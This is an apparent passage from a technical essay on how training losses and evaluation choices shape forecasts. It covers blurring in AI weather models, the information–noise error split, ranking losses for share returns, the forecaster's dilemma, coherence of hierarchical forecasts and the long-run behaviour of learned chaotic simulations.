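To test whether the new detail was useful, the researchers combined nine forecasts started 12 hours apart and scored them as a predictive distribution. For the 500 hPa geopotential five days ahead, the score fell from 84.3 to 80.5 (lower is better). Continuing to train with squared error lowered it to 82.1, so the extra training explains part of the improvement. Rainfall scores became worse at short lead times. Rainfall is never negative and often occurs in small patches, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

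### The cost in squared error, and FastNet

Averaging the nine forecasts removes most of the double penalty, and the error of that average changed little after fine-tuning. For a single forecast, restoring the full spread increases the squared error as described in the previous section, but the increase applies to each scale separately. The squared error is 5% above its minimum where the coherence is 0.9 and 33% above it where the coherence is 0.5. Large-scale waves contain most of the variance in fields such as pressure and are the easiest to predict, so the increase for the whole map should be small until forecasts reach far ahead.

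Results from FastNet, a global model built by Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, support this. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model with the loss from Subich and colleagues, adding weights that made errors at fine scales count for more. The root mean squared error rose by only a few per cent, and the power spectrum stayed much closer to that of real weather. In forecasts of Hurricane Ian, peak winds became more accurate up to about five days ahead, but the storm's central pressure was still too high, probably because the grid was too coarse.

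Squared error also weakens winds for a reason unrelated to the size of features. Weather models usually describe wind by its west–east and south–north components. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to come from the west or the south, the forecast that minimises squared error gives each component its mean, 5 m/s. Together they make a south-westerly wind of about 7 m/s, although both possible winds blow at 10 m/s. Dunstan and colleagues therefore replaced the components in the loss with speed and direction, giving speed five times the weight. The forecast winds became stronger and closer to the real distribution, though the highest speeds remained too low.

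FastNet's maps also contained a faint honeycomb pattern that came from the network's internal mesh rather than from squared error. The loss from Subich and colleagues did not remove it. Penalising errors in the differences between neighbouring points removed it but raised the squared error. A version with all three changes to the loss had nearly the same squared error as the original. This is consistent with the accuracy–realism theorem, which rules out gaining realism without losing accuracy only for a model that already has the lowest attainable error. Meteorological Technology International reported in July 2026 that FastNet was not yet in operational use.

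A later version forecasts the weather over Britain on a 1.5 km grid. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) point out that each wave in an ordinary spectrum extends across the whole map, so matching its power does little to put a particular shower in the right place. They instead used wavelets, which are waves confined to a small area. They trained the same network separately with squared error, a version of the loss from Subich and colleagues, and the wavelet loss.

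The wavelet model's power spectrum was the most realistic of the three. Its errors at individual weather stations were generally slightly higher than the squared-error model's, most clearly for rain. It usually did better when the researchers compared each observation with a neighbourhood of grid points, which reduces the penalty for small errors in location. All three models still underestimated the heaviest rain.

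### Information error and noise error

A model's squared error can fall because the model has learned more about the weather or merely because it has weakened its forecasts. *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2025; journal version 2026) splits the error into two parts to distinguish these cases.

Their method starts from anomalies, which are differences from the climatology, the long-run average for the time of year. One can draw the real anomaly of a whole map as an arrow of length $a_t$, and the forecast anomaly as another arrow of length $a_f$ from the same point. Meteorologists call $a_f$ the activity of the forecast. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the arrows is the correlation of the two anomalies, and the distance between the arrows' tips is the root mean squared error.

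Bonavita and Geer divide that distance into a part along the real anomaly and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{information error}=|a_t-a_f\cos\theta|,\qquad \text{noise error}=a_f\sin\theta .$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the two parts add up to the squared error. In the table, only the strength of the forecast changes, while the length of the real anomaly stays at 1 and the correlation at 0.6.

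| Forecast | Activity | Information error | Noise error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Weakened | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Climatology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exaggerated | 1.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Weakening the forecast reduces the total error because the noise error falls by more than the information error rises. Meteorologists call this the trade-off between accuracy and activity.

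Bonavita and Geer applied the split to GraphCast and ECMWF forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. At 500 hPa, GraphCast still had lower information error, an advantage equivalent to about 12 hours of extra forecast range. For temperature, wind and pressure near the surface, ECMWF's information error was similar or lower, and a significant part of GraphCast's advantage in squared error came from its lower activity.

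The name "information error" is misleading, however, because multiplying the forecast anomalies by a constant can reduce the error, as the last row of the table shows. Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, propose it as a measure of a forecast's ability to distinguish between outcomes, and they say that processing the finished forecast cannot improve this ability. They think forecasters are unlikely to exploit this rescaling, and they recommend monitoring activity as well.

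This affects one of Bonavita and Geer's main examples. Ten days ahead, the average of ECMWF's ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) had a correlation above 0.7 with the real anomalies, against about 0.6 for a single unperturbed forecast. But its projection onto the real anomaly, $a_f\cos\theta$, was shorter, at 549 against 626, and they conclude that the single forecast has more fundamental skill. On these rounded figures, multiplying the average by 1.33 would give it the same activity as the single forecast and a projection of about 730. The information error therefore shows that the average has low activity, but not that it contains less information.

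### Comparisons by scale and lead time

The models with the lowest errors at long lead times are often among the least active. The next table, from Pereira and colleagues, gives root mean squared errors for the 500 hPa geopotential in 2020. PARADIS is their model, and FuXi and Baguan are other neural networks.

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| PARADIS | **38.6** | 748 |
| GraphCast | 41.2 | 734 |
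| FuXi | 42.8 | 634 |
| Baguan | 43.0 | **628** |
| ECMWF high-resolution | 48.6 | 805 |
| Climatology | 821 | 823 |

FuXi and Baguan lose much of their activity after about five days. Weakening a forecast's anomalies can account for error differences of this size. If the ECMWF forecast has realistic activity at ten days, an error of 805 implies a correlation of about 0.52 with the real anomalies. Multiplying its anomalies by 0.52 would lower the error to about 700, below GraphCast's, without adding any information. But when GraphCast's developers compared the two forecasts after optimally blurring both, they found that smoothing did not explain all of GraphCast's advantage.

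Fine detail depends on more than the loss. PARADIS keeps more fine-scale power than GraphCast, and its waves are more coherent with the real ones. It therefore predicts some detail that GraphCast misses, which means part of GraphCast's smoothness came from excess risk that a better model could remove. *AICON* (2026) describes the German weather service's operational AI model, which trained on single three-hour steps and finer data. Its maps are less blurred than those of other models trained on squared error, but still less active at small scales than those of the service's physics-based model. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that networks of different designs make similar errors at large scales, which it attributes to their shared losses and data, but that network design matters more at fine scales.

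Ocean forecasts show the same pattern. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) separates errors in sea-surface temperature and sea level into three ranges of scale. One model was generally the most accurate for temperature at the two larger scales, and another at the finest. Large-scale errors dominate the total, so a model can reach a low loss while reproducing fine structure poorly.

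McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues have assembled forecasts from 11 institutions for the same dates in 2024, which makes such comparisons easier. In *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy–activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts* (2026), Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues ask how much the ranking of AI and physics-based models depends on the measure used and on how similar that measure is to the training loss. In September 2026 they presented *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison*, which splits the error at each scale into information and noise. They have reported only first results, which they say show that the method could make comparisons fairer.

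### Users for whom a smooth map is enough

Smooth maps, like flat price forecasts, can be defended as legitimate estimates of the mean. Bonavita and Geer accept that the expected error will always matter most to people who use the forecasts. The defence holds for anyone who needs a mean. An energy company that estimates next week's heating demand from a country's average temperature loses little by using a smooth map, because local details largely cancel. Someone who needs only a cyclone's track can also use a smooth map.

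A smooth map is not enough for a user whose costs depend nonlinearly on wind speed. A wind turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches its maximum output. If the wind will be 4 or 10 m/s with equal chance, the average of the cubes is 532, but the cube of the average speed is 343. A company that calculated power from the mean wind would therefore underestimate its expected output by 36%.

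Smooth maps can also cause problems for other models that take them as input. Several weather services avoid this by using an AI forecast only to steer the large-scale flow of a physics-based model, which produces the local detail. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report that these hybrids benefit from the AI forecast's accuracy and keep the full range of local extremes.

Neither kind of map would serve an emergency planner well in the three-cell example. The smooth map shows 10 m/s everywhere and might not trigger a warning. The sharp map shows a storm of the right strength but puts it in the wrong cell two times out of three. The planner needs the probability of a 30 m/s wind in each cell, which an ensemble can estimate.

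## What averages over series, steps and rare events leave out

The training risk of a weather model averages over many variables, heights and places, so its designers have to decide how much each one counts. The German weather service's *AICON* gives errors near the ground five times the weight of errors at the top of the atmosphere. Its developers also weighted the variables so that each contributed about equally to the loss at the start of training. If designers average the raw errors without setting weights, how much each variable counts depends on the units of its data.

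Weights fixed in advance, like the double weight on evenings in the electricity specification, do not change the best forecast, but they can affect which of two imperfect models has the lower risk.

### Large series outweigh small ones

Suppose a shop sells about 1,000 units a week of one product and 10 of another. Model A's forecasts are always off by 90 units for the first product and 5 for the second. Model B's are always off by 100 units for the first and 1 for the second.

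| Way of combining the two products | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, in units | **4,062.5** | 5,000.5 |
| Mean squared error after dividing each miss by typical sales | 0.129 | **0.010** |
| Products with the smaller miss | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the misses | 21.2 | **10** |

Model A scores better in raw units because it is slightly more accurate on the large product, even though its errors on the small one are half of sales. Dividing each error by the product's typical sales reverses the ranking. The right weighting depends on the seller. Model A could be a reasonable choice for a shop that loses the same amount on every unit missed, but not for a pharmacy whose slow-selling product is a vital medicine.

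Benchmarks also have to choose how to combine results. *fev-bench* (2025) reports a win rate, which ignores the size of each win, and a score based on the geometric mean of errors relative to a simple baseline. Changing a series' units affects neither. In *It's TIME* (2026), the ranking of models changed when the researchers averaged over individual series instead of whole tasks.

Rescaling errors only helps if every forecast has the same divisor. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) describes a mistake in its first analysis, which divided the errors of a blended forecast by a smaller number than those of the single methods. The blend appeared much worse than making no change, and the result looked statistically overwhelming. The conclusion reversed when every forecast had the same divisor.

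Scale also affects training. Many forecasting models divide each series by a measure of its size, $b$, before processing it. If training then converts the forecasts back to the original units before computing the loss, a scaled error of $e$ becomes a squared error of $b^2e^2$. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares two series that have the same scaled error but differ in scale by a factor of ten. The larger series produces a gradient 10 times as large under absolute or quantile loss, and 100 times as large under squared error. Computing the loss on the scaled values removes the difference. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) explains that the log loss avoids this problem because changing a series' scale only adds a constant to it.

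Series on the same scale can still differ in noise. A series' squared error is its noise floor plus the model's excess risk. Wan and colleagues show that if the noise floors vary much more than the excess risks, ranking series by squared error is almost the same as ranking them by noise. An engineer who tries to improve forecasts for the series with the largest errors may therefore be working mostly on series that no model could forecast better.

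### Distant steps outweigh near ones

Averaging over the forecast horizon has a similar effect. For the autoregressive series discussed earlier, the lowest attainable squared error rises from 0.19 at one step ahead to 0.88 at ten. The first step accounts for 3% of the ten-step total and the last five for 64%. A model whose error is twice the minimum at the first step and equal to the minimum at every other step therefore has an average error only 3% above the minimum. This model would be a poor choice for someone who acts on the next value and updates the forecast every hour.

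*Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways to weight the steps. One weights each step in inverse proportion to its typical loss, so that all steps count equally. In the autoregressive example, doubling the first step's error would then raise the average by 10%. Letting training choose the weights is less helpful, because training can lower the total loss by putting most of the weight on the first step, where errors are smallest.

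*Kairos* (2025), a time-series foundation model, deliberately gives early steps more weight. With a horizon of $H$ steps, step $t$ has a weight of about $(\ln H-\ln t)/H$. In a forecast of 48 half-hours, the first step counts 5.6 times as much as the 24th, and the last counts for almost nothing. This weighting would suit an operator who revises the schedule during the day, but not one who must commit to it in the morning.

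*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) points out that the errors at each step depend on the data, the model and the training algorithm as well as the chosen weights. A designer who needs a certain accuracy at one step therefore has to check that step separately. *Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* (2025) proposes learning the weights from data, along with terms for the correlation between steps. The method improved the accuracy of several models, but learned weights do not reflect which steps matter most to the user.

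### Why a pointwise risk ignores links between series

No choice of weights makes an average of separate errors sensitive to how the errors of different series are linked. Let $\hat y_{it}$ be the forecast for series $i$ at time $t$, and $y_{it}$ the outcome. A pointwise risk is a sum of separate terms:

$$R=\sum_{i,t}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat y_{it},y_{it})\bigr].$$

Squared error, absolute error, quantile loss and log loss usually take this form. Each term depends only on the joint distribution of one forecast and its own outcome, so $R$ stays the same if the dependence between series changes but these joint distributions do not. Whether the forecasts rank the series correctly depends on all the series at once, so the quality of the ranking can change while $R$ does not.

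Investors often measure this ordering by the cross-sectional correlation, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes across all shares at one time. Wan and colleagues construct an example with two shares, where all forecasts and outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each forecast has a correlation of 0.3 with its own share's outcome, so its squared error is $1+1-2\times0.3=1.40$. The two outcomes are uncorrelated with each other, and so are the two forecasts.

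The covariance $g$ between each forecast and the other share's outcome can still vary. With only two shares, the cross-sectional correlation is +1 if the forecasts rank them correctly and −1 if not. Its expected value is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.3-g)$.

| $g$ | Squared error for each share | Correlation between the two errors | Expected cross-sectional correlation | Chance of the right order | Squared error for the total |
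|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0.371 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.194 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | −0.36 | 0.032 | 52% | 1.8 |

If both forecasts are too high by the same amount, the order stays right but the total is off by twice that amount. Equal errors in opposite directions cancel in the total but can reverse the order. The forecaster in this table with the best ranking of the shares therefore has the worst forecast of the total, and the squared error for the separate shares is the same for all three.

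This result is limited to imperfect forecasts with equal risk. The exact conditional mean has the lowest squared error and also orders the shares by expected return as well as the available information allows. A model that predicted this mean exactly would not need a separate term for ranking.

On nearly unpredictable series, a model can be very close to the lowest attainable risk and still miss most of the ordering, because ranking badly adds little squared error. A well-scaled forecast whose correlation with the outcomes is $c$ has a squared error of $1-c^2$ times their variance. Raising $c$ from 0.05 to 0.12 therefore lowers the squared error by only 1.2%, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.57 lowers it by 10%.

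### The experiment on 1,000 US shares

Wan and colleagues tested this on Finance1K, the hourly share data described earlier, with the same small transformer. They trained it on data from 2015 to late 2022 and tested it on later data up to early 2026. The model receives the last 96 hourly values for one share and forecasts the next. The researchers changed only the loss, using squared error, cross-sectional correlation, or a combination that they call Calibrank:

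$$\text{Calibrank}=\text{mean squared error}-\lambda\times\text{average cross-sectional correlation}.$$

The main comparison sets $\lambda=1$. Changes in trading volume, the more predictable target, serve as a control.

| Target | Training loss | Amplitude ratio | Cross-sectional correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.00043 |
| Return | Correlation | 25.3 | 0.124 | 0.42 |
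| Return | Calibrank | 1.84 | 0.126 | 0.0014 |
| Volume change | Squared error | 0.391 | 0.530 | 3.19 |
| Volume change | Correlation | 0.233 | 0.550 | 7.08 |
| Volume change | Calibrank | 0.391 | 0.538 | 3.18 |

Training on correlation improved the ordering of returns. But multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so this loss doesn't control the size of the forecasts, which varied 25 times as much as real returns. Calibrank achieved the same ordering with a squared error about 300 times smaller, though still more than three times that of squared-error training.

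Wan and colleagues treat an amplitude ratio of 1 as the ideal, but their own identity implies that a forecast with a correlation of 0.126 has the lowest squared error when its amplitude ratio is also 0.126. Dividing the Calibrank forecasts by about 15 would bring their amplitude ratio close to that value without changing their order, so better ranking need not increase squared error.

For volume, the choice of loss made little difference to the ordering. This fits the calculation above, because ordering accounts for much more of the squared error when a series is predictable.

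Adding the correlation term also improved the ordering of returns in each of twelve other network designs, raising the average correlation from 0.062 to 0.123 and the average squared error by about a third. Among the designs trained on squared error alone, the one with the lowest squared error also had the best ordering, with a correlation of 0.118. Another had a squared error only 2% higher but a correlation of −0.004, which is no better than chance. Squared error depends on the ordering of returns, but so weakly that small flaws in training can hide the effect.

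The researchers also tested the forecasts with a simple portfolio that bought shares with above-average forecasts and bet against the rest. The portfolio's average hourly return, divided by its standard deviation, was 0.052 after squared-error training, 0.143 after correlation training and 0.170 after training with a version of Calibrank that gave some hours more weight. The difference between the last two is too small, given the variation between training runs, to show which method is better. None of the losses included this measure, so the improvement over squared-error training is good evidence that the better ordering could help an investor. But the calculation doesn't deduct trading costs, and the data cover only shares with long records in one market.

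In their survey of time-series foundation models, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 18 training losses they identified scores all series together at a given time. Public benchmarks can have the same gap. Of the 97 configurations in GIFT-Eval, 43 contain several related series, but the benchmark scores each series separately. A user who needs a model to rank related series correctly can't assume that one with a good benchmark score will do so.

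### Rare extremes and the forecaster's dilemma

An average over days gives little weight to rare events. Suppose demand peaks on one day in 100. One model has a mean squared error of 1 on ordinary days and 4 on peak days, for an average of 1.03. Another has 0.95 on ordinary days and 8 on peak days, for an average of 1.02. The second model has the lower risk, even though its mean squared error is twice as high on the days that matter most to a grid operator.

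Squared error gives large misses more weight than absolute error does. In *QuitoBench*, the two measures ranked models almost identically on some groups of predictable series, with a rank correlation of up to 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.44 on one group of less predictable series.

A common response is to score forecasts only on the days when an extreme occurred, which rewards alarmists and so creates the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. Each day's outcome is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster reports $\mu$, while the alarmist always reports $\mu + 2.5$.

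| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, days with an outcome above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, $\mu$ | **0.67** | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Alarmist, $\mu+2.5$ | 6.96 | **1.61** |

The last column covers the days with the highest 5% of outcomes. Very high outcomes are usually partly due to noise, so $\mu$ is lower than the outcome on most of these days. When the outcome is 2, for example, $\mu$ averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average and the alarmist's is too high by 1.17. The alarmist loses this advantage if the series is predictable enough, because high outcomes then come mostly from a high $\mu$.

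Keeping only the extreme days gives them a weight of 1 and all other days a weight of 0. Gneiting's theorem on weighted losses then implies that the best forecast under squared error is the mean of the outcomes above the threshold, however unlikely those outcomes are.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecast was good. Even an honest, reliable forecast will look too low on such days. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a sell-out runs no risk, because nobody checks the forecast on ordinary days.

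Other ways of selecting days can reward dishonest forecasts. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that scores two rainfall systems only when at least one forecast or the observation reaches 20 mm. If neither honest forecast reaches 20 mm, the day counts only if at least 20 mm of rain falls. A forecaster may then get the best score by forecasting 19.9 mm.

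The problem also appeared in real data when Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing coefficients and volatility beat a simpler one over the whole period, but the simpler model scored better when they counted only the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. For inflation, scoring only the high-inflation quarters made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is a strong sign that this way of scoring is faulty.

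Weighted scoring rules avoid the dilemma by attaching weights to levels of the quantity being forecast instead of to outcomes. Let $F(u)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $u$. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

$$\int w(u)\bigl(F(u)-\mathbf 1\{y\le u\}\bigr)^2\,du ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le u\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $u$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $w(u)$ to 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it means that only the probabilities of high values count. They count every day, however, so false alarms raise the score. This is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected score. In the simulation, it gives the perfect forecaster 0.018, the forecaster who ignores $\mu$ 0.019 and the alarmist 0.575.

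Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for point forecasts. Taggart later provided one by splitting squared error into parts that are each consistent for the mean. For a forecast $z$, an outcome $y$ and a threshold $a$, the part that emphasises high values is:

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Both below $a$ | 0 |
| Both at or above $a$ | $(y-z)^2$ |
| Only the outcome reaches $a$ | $(y-a)^2$ |
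| Only the forecast reaches $a$ | $(z-a)^2+2(z-a)(a-y)$ |

The last row gives the penalty for a false alarm. In Taggart's synthetic example, two systems have similar overall squared errors, but splitting the error shows that one is better at low values and the other at high ones.

Weighted scores are better for detecting alarmist forecasts than for measuring skill. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with $a=1.64$, Taggart's score has an expected value of about 3.3 for the alarmist but 0.016 for both the perfect forecast and a constant forecast of 0. The perfect forecast of the mean reaches 1.64 on only about two days in 1,000, so its information about $\mu$ rarely affects the score. For someone who needs warnings, a forecast of the probability of an extreme is more useful than a forecast of the mean.

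Test data must also contain enough extremes. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were often no better than unweighted ones at distinguishing between forecasters. If no outcome in the data exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the lower probability gets the better weighted score, even if that probability was much too low.

### Totals and parts

Links between series also matter when their forecasts have to add up to the forecast for their total. As described earlier, the best forecasts under squared error add up because they are means, while those under absolute or percentage error usually don't. The size of the discrepancy depends on how the series move together. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* calculates the discrepancy for two products with the same skewed distribution of demand.

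| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the best forecasts for each product | 4 | 3.36 | 1.39 |
| Best forecast of the total, correlation 0.78 | 4 | 3.42 | 1.67 |
| Best forecast of the total, independent demands | 4 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Best forecast of the total, correlation −0.66 | 4 | 3.83 | 3.56 |

The best forecasts for the separate products are the same in all three cases, so training a model only on each product's error gives it no information about which total is right. The commentary recommends squared error for forecasts that must add up, but other losses that are consistent for the mean, such as QLIKE, would also work.

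Adding quantiles across series can miss the quantile of the total by much more. In *Coherence is not enough*, Hu and Kang (2026) forecast quarterly tourist trips in 76 Australian regions. The sum of the regions' 95th percentiles exceeded the 95th percentile of the national total by more than 3 million trips in every quarter, and the typical gap was 1.6 times the width of the national 90% forecast range. Adding the regional percentiles assumes that every region has an exceptionally busy quarter at once.

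The sum of the percentiles can also be too low. If each of two products has a 4% chance of selling one unit and otherwise sells none, both 95th percentiles are 0. If their sales are independent, the chance of at least one sale is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the total is 1. Hu and Kang show that, for continuous distributions, quantiles add up at every level only if all the series always rise and fall together. A warehouse manager who needs a high percentile of total demand should therefore request a forecast of the total rather than add up the stores' percentiles.

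Forcing forecasts to add up does not make them suitable for a decision. Hu and Kang consider dividing 85 units of stock between two stores with average demands of 40 and 60 units. Six methods of making the figures add up to 85 gave the first store between 27.5 and 51.1 units. Running out was much more costly at that store, so the division with the lowest expected cost gave it 51.1. The most expensive division cost 61% more. It gave each store the demand expected there if total demand turned out to be 85, which does not determine how best to divide 85 units of stock.

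## Models trained one step ahead and used for long simulations

The water company that plans for droughts needs a model that can simulate decades of rainfall. Engineers usually train such a model to predict the next value from true past values. To run a simulation, they start the model with real data and feed each output back in as the next input. Soon all the model's inputs are its own outputs, and some are unlike anything in its training data. Machine-learning researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this difference between training and use.

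The training risk measures the error of a single step predicted from true inputs, but the company depends on how the model behaves when it runs on its own outputs. The simulation must have realistic statistics, but it does not have to match the rainfall on any particular day.

### An error of 0.01 in one coefficient

Take the earlier autoregressive series, but with a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 0.9:

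$$x_{t+1}=0.99\,x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The noise has a variance of 0.0199, which keeps the variance of the series at 1. Suppose training estimates the coefficient as 1.00. The forecast then differs from the conditional mean by $0.01x_t$, which adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error. The risk is 0.0200, only 0.5% above the minimum of 0.0199. With 200 past values, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.01, so an error of this size would not be unusual.

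To simulate the series, an engineer adds a random shock at each step, with a variance of 0.02 to match the model's one-step errors. Without shocks, even the correct model's path would decay to a flat line. In the real series, each step removes 1% of the distance from the average, which stops the variance from growing without limit. A coefficient of 1.00 removes this pull towards the average, so the simulation's variance grows by 0.02 at every step. An estimate of 0.98 has the same one-step risk as 1.00 but removes 2% of the distance at each step, twice the real pull.

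| Steps after a known starting value | Variance of the real series | Simulation with 1.00 | Simulation with 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0199 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.51 |

A water company that used the coefficient 0.98 would underestimate the depth and length of droughts, and with 1.00 it would soon see impossible values.

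Better training only made the forecast flatter on the ±1 series, but it would help here because the coefficient with the lowest risk also gives the right variance. However, the risk depends so weakly on the coefficient that a model can be very close to the minimum risk and still be useless for simulation.

### What to require of a simulated chaotic system

If two simulations of the linear series start close together and receive the same shocks, the distance between them shrinks by 1% a step. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially even without shocks, until they are as large as the system's normal range of movement. While the distance $d$ between two paths is small, it grows roughly as

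$$d(t)\approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A forecast with an initial error of $d(0)$ therefore stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ for a time of about $\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\Delta}{d(0)}$, a rule that *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) also gives.

The standard example is the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.91, so a forecast with an initial error of a thousandth of the tolerance stays within the tolerance for about 7.6 time units. Reducing the initial error to a millionth of the tolerance only doubles that time.

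A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has variables. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian at step $t$, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change in the state affects the next state. The exponents are

$$\lambda_i=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\ln\sigma_i\bigl(J_T\cdots J_2J_1\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value, the factor by which the product stretches or shrinks a small displacement in one direction. For the linear series, the only exponent is $\ln 0.99\approx-0.01$, and the wrong coefficient changes it to 0. According to *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026), the Lorenz exponents are 0.91, 0 and −14.57. The large negative one means that paths return very quickly to the attractor, the set of states in which the system eventually stays.

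Nobody can predict the exact path of a chaotic system far ahead. A designer can instead require a model to have the right long-run distribution of states and the right Lyapunov exponents. Neither requirement is enough alone. A model that drew past states at random would reproduce the distribution but not how the system moves from one state to the next. Shifting every state of an accurate model by the same amount would leave the exponents unchanged but make the distribution wrong.

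### Low one-step error with the wrong long-run behaviour

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, observed that networks trained on squared error can be accurate over short periods but often fail to reproduce the statistics of a chaotic system. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, looked for the cause. They trained networks on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system, spaced 0.01 time units apart. The main network's average error was below 5% on 8,000 test points. They then ran the networks on their own predictions and compared the results with the Lorenz system.

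Each type of network was trained twice, once on squared error alone and once with an added penalty for errors in the Jacobian. The distance between distributions in the table is roughly the average distance the simulated states would have to move to match the real ones.

| Network | Training loss | Distance between long-run distributions | Error in the Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Squared error | 18.97 | 9.70 |
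| Fully connected | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual | Squared error | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier | Squared error | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 |

The two versions had similar one-step accuracy, so a designer could not have detected the difference from one-step error. The damage to the distribution varied greatly between networks, but all three had wrong exponents after training on squared error. The main network's positive exponent was about right but its negative one was wrong, so a designer who checked only how fast nearby paths separate would have missed the fault.

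A function can have accurate values but inaccurate derivatives. Adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its values by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. The ripple barely affects the squared error, but the slope determines whether small differences grow or shrink at each step of a simulation.

In a larger system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with 127 variables, the best network trained on squared error reproduced only 2 of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, whereas the best one trained with the Jacobian reproduced more than half.

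### Foundation models on chaotic systems

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, ran a similar test on pre-trained forecasting models. They gave each model 2,000 steps from each of 54 simulated systems that their own model, DynaMix, had not seen in training. They then measured each forecast's error over the next 10 steps and its statistics over 10,000 steps. DynaMix, which has only about 10,000 parameters, had a short-range error similar to that of the best competitors, but it reproduced the systems' long-run statistics clearly better than Chronos, TimesFM and the other models did.

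On the Lorenz system, forecasts from one version of Chronos had a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.02. The same method gave 0.87 for the true system and 0.96 for DynaMix's forecasts. An exponent near zero indicates a cycle, and Chronos was repeating a stretch of its input, a fault called context parroting. Other models' forecasts settled at a constant value.

The earlier *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) was more favourable. It showed a Chronos forecast that closely matched the Lorenz system at both short and long range, though Zhang and Gilpin warned that a different starting point could make the result much worse. Hemmer and Durstewitz reply that a repeated piece of a real path can look convincing on a plot.

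Their tests on real series show how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. The table gives the average absolute error over 120 days of air pressure and 80 hours of road traffic, and a measure of the difference between the long-run distributions. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Model | Air pressure: error | Air pressure: long-run difference | Traffic: error | Traffic: long-run difference |
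|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMix | 9.03 | **0.39** | 6.93 | 0.81 |
| Chronos | 9.05 | 6.68 | **3.16** | **0.40** |
| TimesFM | **8.41** | 9.59 | 3.66 | 0.43 |

For air pressure, TimesFM had the lowest error and the worst long-run distribution. For traffic, Chronos was best on both measures, probably because traffic follows a weekly cycle, so a model can continue the series well by repeating past values.

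This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differ in design and data. For example, many forecast each variable separately, which loses the links between variables that drive a chaotic system. Panda is a more telling case because its developers trained it entirely on simulated dynamical systems, including variants of the test systems. They trained it for short-range prediction, and it too failed in the long run. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that Panda followed a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles before its forecasts went wrong.

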